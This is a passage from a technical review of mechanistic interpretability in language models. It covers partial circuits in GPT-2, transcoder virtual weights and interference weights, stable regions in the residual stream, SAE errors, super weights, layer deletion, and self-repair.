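These are case studies of a few heads, so they don't show how common the problem is, but there are hints of a similar problem in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ran it on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers also helped predict the next token. A boundary around the 26 heads that holds for one kind of sentence may therefore not hold for text in general. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, so that studying any single head wouldn't reveal them, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

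### Predicting and controlling behaviour with a partial circuit

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so the model should do worse when both are. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to a passage in which John gives Mary some milk, so that both names occurred twice before the model chose a name. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence named John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. The incomplete circuit therefore led to a correct prediction, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such passages without it.

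Intervening on the four inhibition heads also steered the model. These heads send the name movers both the identity and the position of the name to avoid. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried the wrong position changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. When the outputs also carried the wrong name, it fell to −3.16, close to the normal value with its sign reversed. This didn't require understanding the other 140 heads. Kadem and Zheng cite recent work that suppresses toxic output by intervening on selected heads.

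Intervening on selected heads can have side effects, which are one way to detect leaks. Nam and colleagues trained gates to stop a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from inferring a task from examples while keeping its ability to follow a written instruction, or the reverse. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Suppressing instructions separated the two abilities almost cleanly: accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only to 92% with examples. Suppressing examples reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, as intended, but also reduced accuracy with an instruction from 98% to 21%. On this task, the heads shut off to block the examples evidently also helped the model follow instructions.

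## Unused and harmful connections between features

Heads and neurons often mix unrelated functions, so an obvious remedy is to describe the network in terms of features and read the connections between them from the weights. Researchers have become fairly good at finding features, but the connections are still hard to read because superposition links nearly every earlier feature to nearly every later one.

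### Transcoders and virtual weights

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block. Researchers train it to produce the block's output from the block's input, using many more units, called features, than the stream has dimensions and keeping almost all of them at zero on any one token. Each feature has an encoder vector, $e$, the direction it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector, $d$, the direction it writes along. A feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the incoming vector if that product exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise.

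The influence of one feature on a later one then splits neatly into two factors, as Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, explain. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ on the current token, it adds

$$a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the input of a later feature $t$. The first factor depends on the text. The second is fixed, and it is the virtual weight between the two features. If it is 0.5 and $s$ has an activation of 3, then $t$ receives 1.5 from $s$, whatever else is in the text. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, point out that with transcoders in place, the paths through MLPs and through the heads' value and output matrices are strictly linear. One can therefore calculate these effects exactly, without the gradient estimates that attribution patching needs.

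In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The virtual weight from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then the dot product of $t$'s encoder vector $e_t$ with the sum of the decoder vectors that $s$ writes before $t$ reads. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ten million features form nearly 50 trillion pairs in different layers, and each pair has a virtual weight.

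### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why these weights would be hard to read even if every feature were perfectly clean. Suppose a model has three features in one layer and three in the next, and should connect each to its counterpart with a strength of 1 and make no other connections. The stream between them has only two dimensions. The best the model can do is to space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the later features read along the same three directions, the nine virtual weights are

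$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model needs three of these nine connections, and the other six arise because the directions overlap. No other choice of directions would remove all six, because a linear map through two dimensions has rank at most 2, and the intended matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank 3.

Whether the unwanted weights do damage depends on which features occur together. If only feature 1 is present, the counterparts of features 2 and 3 receive −0.5 each, and a threshold at zero removes these negative values. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their counterparts each receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what they should. So the same weight of −0.5 between features 1 and 2 is harmful if they occur together and has no effect if they never do.

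The size of a weight doesn't reliably show whether a connection is real either. Suppose the model needs only a weak connection of 0.2 between feature 3 and its counterpart. The counterpart's input vector is then one fifth as long, so its unwanted input weights shrink to −0.1. The four unwanted weights into the other two counterparts stay at −0.5. Sorting the nine weights by size would therefore put four spurious connections ahead of a real one.

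### A toy model of interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this crowding of the connections weight superposition. They ask readers to treat their informal note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. In their first experiment, a small network has to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then recover them. It needs only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the needed weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the unneeded weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that appears in two separately trained models is therefore more likely to be real, provided researchers can tell which features correspond.

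In that network the needed weights were also larger than the rest, which is not what Olah and colleagues had seen in real language models. They therefore built a harder case, in which the network must learn

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $v$ is −0.1 for every output, and $A$ is a random matrix that is mostly zeros. There are 128 features and only 16 dimensions between input and output. Of the 16,384 virtual weights, only about 205 correspond to a connection in $A$. Here the real and the spurious weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them.

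Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weight and the weight in an ideal network that has room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If the ideal weight is 1.0 and the observed weight is 0.6, the first definition gives an interference of −0.4, while under the second the whole weight is real because the network does worse without it. The second is easier to apply to a language model, where nobody knows the ideal weights.

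In a further experiment, Olah and colleagues showed that useless connections can become large. They used two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets were more spread out than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Features that never occur together can't interfere with each other, so training did little to keep these weights small.

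Interference weights are still part of the network and can affect its output on unusual inputs. Some researchers suspect that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than real ones for alignment, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

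### Reweighting by coactivation

Ameisen and colleagues ran into the problem in their 18-layer model. They took a feature that promotes the names of games and listed its largest virtual weights. Many of the features at the other end had no clear connection to games. To filter these out, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. The simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), is

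$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{I}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

where $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large set of texts, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the target feature is active and 0 otherwise. Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, a second version, target-weighted ERA or TWERA, gives more influence to texts on which the target is strongly active:

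$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Suppose a target feature has a virtual weight of 2.0 from a feature that is never active when the target is, and a virtual weight of 0.1 from a feature whose activation is always 5 when the target is active. The first connection scores 0 and the second scores 0.5. When the connections were sorted by this score, many more of the game feature's connections made sense, and the sensible ones from the original list were still there.

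The example also shows that a tiny virtual weight can reach the top of the list if its source is active often enough. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with high TWERA scores. The reweighting therefore changes the order of the remaining connections as well as removing spurious ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the reweighting makes the result sensitive to the dataset. If a source is active in 80% of the cases where the target is active in news articles, but in only 5% of those cases in computer code, the same connection can score 16 times as high on news as on code. This sacrifices what made the weights attractive, which was that they don't depend on the text. But some dependence on data is unavoidable, because a connection can only be called unused relative to a particular set of texts.

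Inhibition is a more serious problem for reweighting. When one feature reliably stops another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero however important the connection is. Ameisen and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. Reweighting would delete these connections, which explain why the model answers.

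Studying a narrow domain also avoids the problem. Ameisen and colleagues studied only the features active on sums of two-digit numbers, 2,931 of them in the 18-layer model, and could interpret most of the connections. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for answers ending in 5. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead kept only virtual weights that were statistical outliers, then ran the model to check that the tokens these weights identified activated the feature. This works for features that respond to particular words but misses real connections of ordinary size.

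The toy model can be used to compare scoring methods because its right answer is known. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns the scores. At every training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps approximately the $k$ highest-scoring weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The researchers rebuilt the harder toy model with one change: they fixed the matrix that compresses the features instead of training it, because this reproduced the original pattern most reliably. The learned scores and a gradient-based method did far better than ERA, TWERA, the raw weights or the frequency of joint activation.

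They also criticised the original measure, which removes one weight at a time and so ignores combinations. When they kept only the top $k$ weights and removed all the others together, the learned scores gave the best results. At some values of $k$ the loss was even lower than in the complete network, so the harmful weights were measurably increasing the loss as a group. The method has an advantage in this test because it trains on almost the same quantity. The network is also small, with only 16,384 virtual weights. Still, the result suggests that the poor performance of coactivation scores has more to do with the scores than with the problem.

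### Expanding a one-layer language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most thorough study of interference weights in a model trained on real text. The model has one layer and about 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, an MLP block of 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The researchers trained it on English text and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP block.

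They then multiplied out every path through the stream, which gave an explicit virtual weight for each pair of endpoints. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in total, so the size of each family of weights follows directly:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Logits | 21 million |
| Inputs | Features | 21 million |
| Features | Logits | 17 million |
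| Inputs, through each of 4 heads | Logits | 84 million |
| Inputs, through each of 4 heads | Features | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs | Attention scores of 4 heads | 105 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters. Those parameters determine all the virtual weights except the ones that involve the transcoder, which has its own parameters. In the original model, one virtual weight can't be changed without changing many others. The expanded model allows each to be changed separately, so they can be tested individually.

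### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each token's logit on text $x$, and $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance of those amounts across the vocabulary, counting each token in proportion to its predicted probability $p$. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

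For a weight $w$ that affects only one logit, $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. Suppose $w$ is 2.0 and the source is a token that makes up one in a thousand tokens of text, with $s = 1$ whenever it occurs. If the model then typically gives the target token a probability of 10%, the effectiveness is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ nats. If it gives the target a probability of one in a million, because other paths argue strongly against that token, the effectiveness is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The weight is the same size in both cases, but its effect is 90,000 times smaller in the second.

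For weights that feed a feature, the researchers calculate what the feature's activation would have been without the weight, including whether it would have crossed its threshold. This lets them measure the effect of a weight that keeps a feature switched off, which they cannot do with ERA and TWERA.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one removes the weight, so it is positive for a useful weight and negative for a harmful one. For a weight to a single logit it is

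$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbb{I}(j \text{ is the next token})\big]$$

Suppose $w$ and $s$ are both 1 and the model gives token $j$ a probability of 10%. Without the weight, the probability would be 3.9%. If $j$ is not the next token, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065 nats. If $j$ is the next token, removing it raises the loss by 0.935 nats. The weight therefore helps on average if $j$ comes next more than 6.5% of the time. Even a very useful weight of this kind is harmful on most of the tokens where it acts. This is why Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to tell whether a typical weight's helpfulness is positive or negative, and why they measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples. They calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, but over 537 million tokens.

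### What follows "IN"

The training text includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position ranks "Mrs" highest, the attention path ranks "ely" highest, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths raise its score somewhat.

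The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, so it is a clear example of an interference weight. It persists because it does little damage. Other paths lower the logit of "utions" so much that the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few are also plausible endings in capital letters.

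Sorting virtual weights by size works for some of the transcoder's features but fails for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raise the building blocks of Chinese characters and are very helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights point to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down, but some harmful weights stay near the top among helpful ones.

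The third feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mainly in blocks of declarations in computer code. Attention brings in evidence of code from tokens such as "public", both at line breaks and at other blank spaces, and strong negative weights from the other blank spaces keep the feature off there. The line break's own weight is weak. The largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but the same positions also reach the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so their combined effect is roughly constant. An investigator who looked only at the direct weights would miss both this cancellation and the main input, the evidence of code, and might conclude that the feature detects how far into the text a token is.

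### Removing millions of weights at once

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern across the model when they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because a harmful weight with a large effect on the output would raise the loss noticeably, and training would correct it.

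They then removed weights together, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Removing 70% of the connections, 232 million weak ones, lowers the probability the model gives the right token by only about 1%. This is better evidence than testing connections one at a time, because many weak connections could have a large combined effect. However, the 1% is an average over ordinary text, and the losses could be concentrated on unusual texts. A connection whose source is very rare gets a low effectiveness even if it matters a great deal whenever the source occurs.

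Together, the harmful weights may do roughly 0.5 nats of harm, although the average one accounts for only a few billionths of a nat. This estimate is scaled up from a random sample of 7,765 weights, in which the helpful weights had a combined benefit of 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the harmful ones a combined harm of 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirteenth as much. The estimate is rough because the effects of removing single weights don't simply add up. By the same calculation, the helpful weights contribute about 6.1 nats, but the whole model improves on random guessing by only 4.9.

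### Mostly dispensable and still dense

In the same random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The first figure overstates how many weights the model needs, because an effect too small to measure will come out positive about half the time by chance. But Turner and colleagues report that the share is still in the tens of percent when counting only weights whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero.

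Helpfulness is concentrated in a small share of the 331 million connections. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of them account for 90% of all the positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. Most connections do very little and are therefore probably dispensable.

The same figures are less encouraging for someone who hopes to read the model, because 2.43% of 331 million is still 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Accounting for 99% of the helpfulness takes 45 million. When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness and removed 99% of them, leaving about as many as the original has parameters, performance was much worse. These results are for a model with only one layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Eight million weights could still be an improvement on 2.9 million parameters if each weight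 made sense on its own, but nobody has checked this.

Turner and colleagues suspect that no way of ranking these weights would give a much sparser model, because helpfulness is the most direct measure of whether a weight matters, and many weights are helpful. They think looking for different units is more promising, since the same computation might need fewer connections between them.

The model's simplicity made these measurements possible but limits how far they apply to larger models. It has no normalisation layers, so a virtual weight has the same effect whatever else is in the residual stream. In GPT-2, the effect would also depend on the length of the whole residual stream vector. The model has only one layer, so features can't form chains across layers. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP block perfectly. The researchers added its errors back in to keep the predictions exact,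 but these errors aren't attributed to any weight, and several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things. Part of the density could therefore come from poor features. This objection doesn't apply to the "IN" example, because the path from tokens to logits doesn't involve the transcoder. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

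### Overlap that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between features can be useful if the features tend to occur together. Suppose features 1 and 2 are always present together at equal strength, and have to share a single dimension. If each writes and reads with a weight of 0.71, the reader of feature 1 receives 0.5 from feature 1 and 0.5 from feature 2 as interference, which add up to the correct value. The squared weights add up to 1.0, compared with 2.0 if each feature had its own dimension, so a penalty on squared weights favours sharing.

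To test this on realistic data, the researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained a network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so "December", for instance, contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as other researchers have observed in language models. Such arrangements were most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The network still used thresholds to remove overlap that didn't help.

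These small networks only reconstruct their input, so it is unclear how much of the overlap in language models is useful in this way. But the result makes it risky to dismiss a connection just because it links features with different meanings. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, the connection from "December" to "Christmas" is not interference, because removing it would raise the loss. Useful overlap might also explain some of the many slightly helpful weights in their model, although they did not test for it. Such overlap is useful only when the features are correlated, so the same connection would produce errors in shipping records, where "December" appears without "Christmas".

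## What disturbances of different sizes reveal

The experiments on interference weights removed each connection completely. An experimenter can also change a part's output slightly, halve it or double it, and the part can be anything from a single weight to a whole layer. Disturbances therefore vary in how large the change is and how much of the network it covers. Both affect whether a proposed module looks isolated, and a result at one size often does not hold at another.

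### Stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured how far GPT-2 small's residual stream can be disturbed before the model's predictions change. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and disturbed the last token's vector near the start of the model. They turned the vector in a random direction without changing its length and recorded the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. The divergence barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees, a large displacement of 0.68 times its length (2 sin 20°). When they started from an artificial vector, drawn at random with the mean and covariance of real ones, the predictions began to change as soon as they turned it.

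A network that stores features in superposition and uses thresholds to filter out the interference should show a flat stretch like this. A random disturbance of length 10 in 768 dimensions typically adds 10 × 0.036 = 0.36 along any one feature direction. If later neurons respond only to changes above 0.5, most of them will not respond. At length 20 the typical addition is 0.72, and many neurons respond together. A disturbance of length 10 along a single feature adds the full 10 to that feature, so it passes the threshold easily. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that there may be more trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on vectors it would never produce itself.

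Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar behaviour in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts with different last words and replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with a blend,

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the vectors from the two prompts and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the last layer's output had moved. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output hardly moved at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and hardly moved again. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, and they think "mist" and "dust" probably lie in the same one.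 They scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight line may still represent a small change.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign between the two ends of a path that seemed to cross only one boundary. Counting the units that respond to a disturbance would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect on the predictions.

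Stable regions help modular interpretation because a leak that stays within one barely changes the output on that text. But several leaks that are harmless individually can cross the boundary together. Suppose the output changes sharply once a disturbance is longer than 8, and two outside parts each add a vector of length 7 in perpendicular directions. Either vector alone stays inside the region, but their sum has a length of about 9.9 and crosses the boundary.

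### The direction of the change

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing a vector towards another real activation changed GPT-2 small's predictions sooner than pushing it towards a random one, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to real features. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. Moving from $x$ towards $y$ gives $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha y$, which removes part of $x$ as well as adding $y$. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves $x$ intact. In the middle of GPT-2 small, averaged over about two million tokens, this had less effect. It also had hardly more effect than adding the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance. Part of the apparent sensitivity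 to features had therefore been sensitivity to losing the original activation, which also happens in an ablation.

The choice of random direction matters just as much for judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Unlike a transcoder, it reproduces the activation it receives. The reproduction is imperfect, and any explanation that uses only the SAE's features leaves out the difference, called the SAE error.

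Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reproduction changed the predictions much more than a random change of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this for random changes spread evenly over all directions. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which means that much of an evenly spread change goes into directions the model hardly uses. The SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with random changes that had a realistic covariance, although the comparison varied from layer to layer.

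However, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the errors are not random noise. An explanation that leaves out the error therefore leaves out something that depends on the input, which is a leak if later parts of the network use it.

Pushing an activation along an SAE feature always had more effect than an evenly spread random change. It had more effect than the realistic random changes for some SAEs and less for others. The effect was larger for SAEs that used fewer features per token.

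Some SAEs are trained end to end, which means they are trained to preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim stretched the errors of these SAEs to different lengths. The predictions changed little up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are 82 apart on average. Someone who tested only lengths up to 40 would wrongly conclude that these directions have little effect on the predictions.

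A vector made of plausible features can also behave unlike a real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built from SAE features. If an experimenter inserts such a vector into a model to test a module, a small disturbance may have an effect it would not have in normal use.

### Why a gradient and a removal can disagree

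A gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change, so it can rank parts differently from a test that removes them. In an invented example with three parts, removing part A's output raises the loss in proportion to the amount removed, up to 0.2 nats. Removing up to half of part B's output has no effect, but removing more makes the loss jump by 2.0 nats. Removing part C's output has a steep effect at first, but after the first 1%, a later part compensates for any further removal.

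| Part | Gradient (nats per full removal) | Effect of removing 10% | Effect of removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Part C ranks first by gradient, part A by 10% reduction, and part B by complete removal. All three measurements are correct. The gradient is the right measurement for predicting the effect of a tiny adjustment, but it does not detect the effect of removing B. Hanna and colleagues' averaged gradient can detect that effect if one of its steps falls near the jump.

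### A single weight that ruins a model

A part's size doesn't always predict how much its removal matters. In an extreme case, Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) found individual weights whose removal destroys a language model's ability to predict text. They located these "super weights" by tracing unusually large activations back to the weights that produce them.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. The table gives each model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

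| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Mistral-7B was the only model that lost just one weight, but its result is enough to refute the idea that one connection never matters. OLMo-1B's rise in perplexity is equivalent to 8.2 nats of extra loss. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose even more, but the model kept most of its accuracy on the questions, which only require it to rank four given answers.

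In five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the largest weights and saw practically no effect. The largest weights in the Qwen model were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size alone does not identify a super weight. They chose these weights by size rather than by tracing large activations, so these models may still have super weights.

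In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples, so the spikes are not a response to particular inputs. This also limits what interpreters can learn from a super weight. If removing a weight disrupts nearly everything, the experiment shows that every module depends on it but shows little about what any module does.

One cannot treat super weights as a separate module either. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest in OLMo-1B, the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. They attribute the drop to changing the important weights without the rest of the layer, which breaks the coordination between them.

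A super weight connects one MLP neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would spread the same connection over many entries of the weight matrix. A single weight can therefore matter so much partly because of how these models use individual coordinates.

### Removing or swapping whole layers

Many models still work fairly well after a disturbance as large as losing a whole layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that removing any layer except the first caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity.

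This could mean that layers depend little on each other. If a layer depended on the previous layer's exact output, swapping the two should do serious damage. But a model would also survive the loss of a layer if the next layer adjusted to it, and there is now direct evidence of such adjustment.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averages about −0.2 and is as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If both contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels one fifth of the first. Layers further apart show no such opposition on average.

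To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's contribution by values between 0 and 2 before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that this replacement may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

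The corrections are also selective. The researchers calculated how the next layer responds to a small change in each direction of its input. Among the 50 directions in which a layer's contribution was largest, the next layer removed about one unit for every unit added in one group, and added about half a unit more in another. If a layer adds 3 units in a direction from the first group and 4 in a direction from the second, about 0 and 6 remain after the next layer. Those 50 directions account for just over 15% of the contribution's variance, so much of the contribution may pass through with less change.

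A boundary between two neighbouring layers would be a poor place to divide these models. A feature found in one layer's output may be gone one layer later, and someone who studied only the first layer would then wrongly conclude that the rest of the model uses it. The number of corrections made by later layers also depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggers about 12.4 corrections as it passes through the model, compared with 7.6 for the token "sustainability".

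GPT-2 and the Phi models show no such pattern. Because so much circuit research uses GPT-2, researchers may overestimate how independent neighbouring layers are in other models.

### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network change their output in a way that makes up for a removed part. The most detailed early study is *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain person plays, and removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

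They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they remove the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

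One reason was that another attention layer compensated for the removed one. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

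Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

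$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the measured change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that had supported the right answer even raised that answer's logit. An average such as 70% therefore doesn't show how much self-repair occurs in a particular prediction, and dividing by it doesn't correct an ablation result.

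The same amount of self-repair can also arise in two ways. Suppose head P adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also stops N from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Alternatively, N may normally do nothing and add 0.7 when P is missing, which makes it a backup. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3 in both cases. In the first, 0.3 is the net contribution of P and the response it causes, so any explanation of the intact model has to include N. In the second, P contributes the full 1.0 in the intact model, and N matters only after P is removed.

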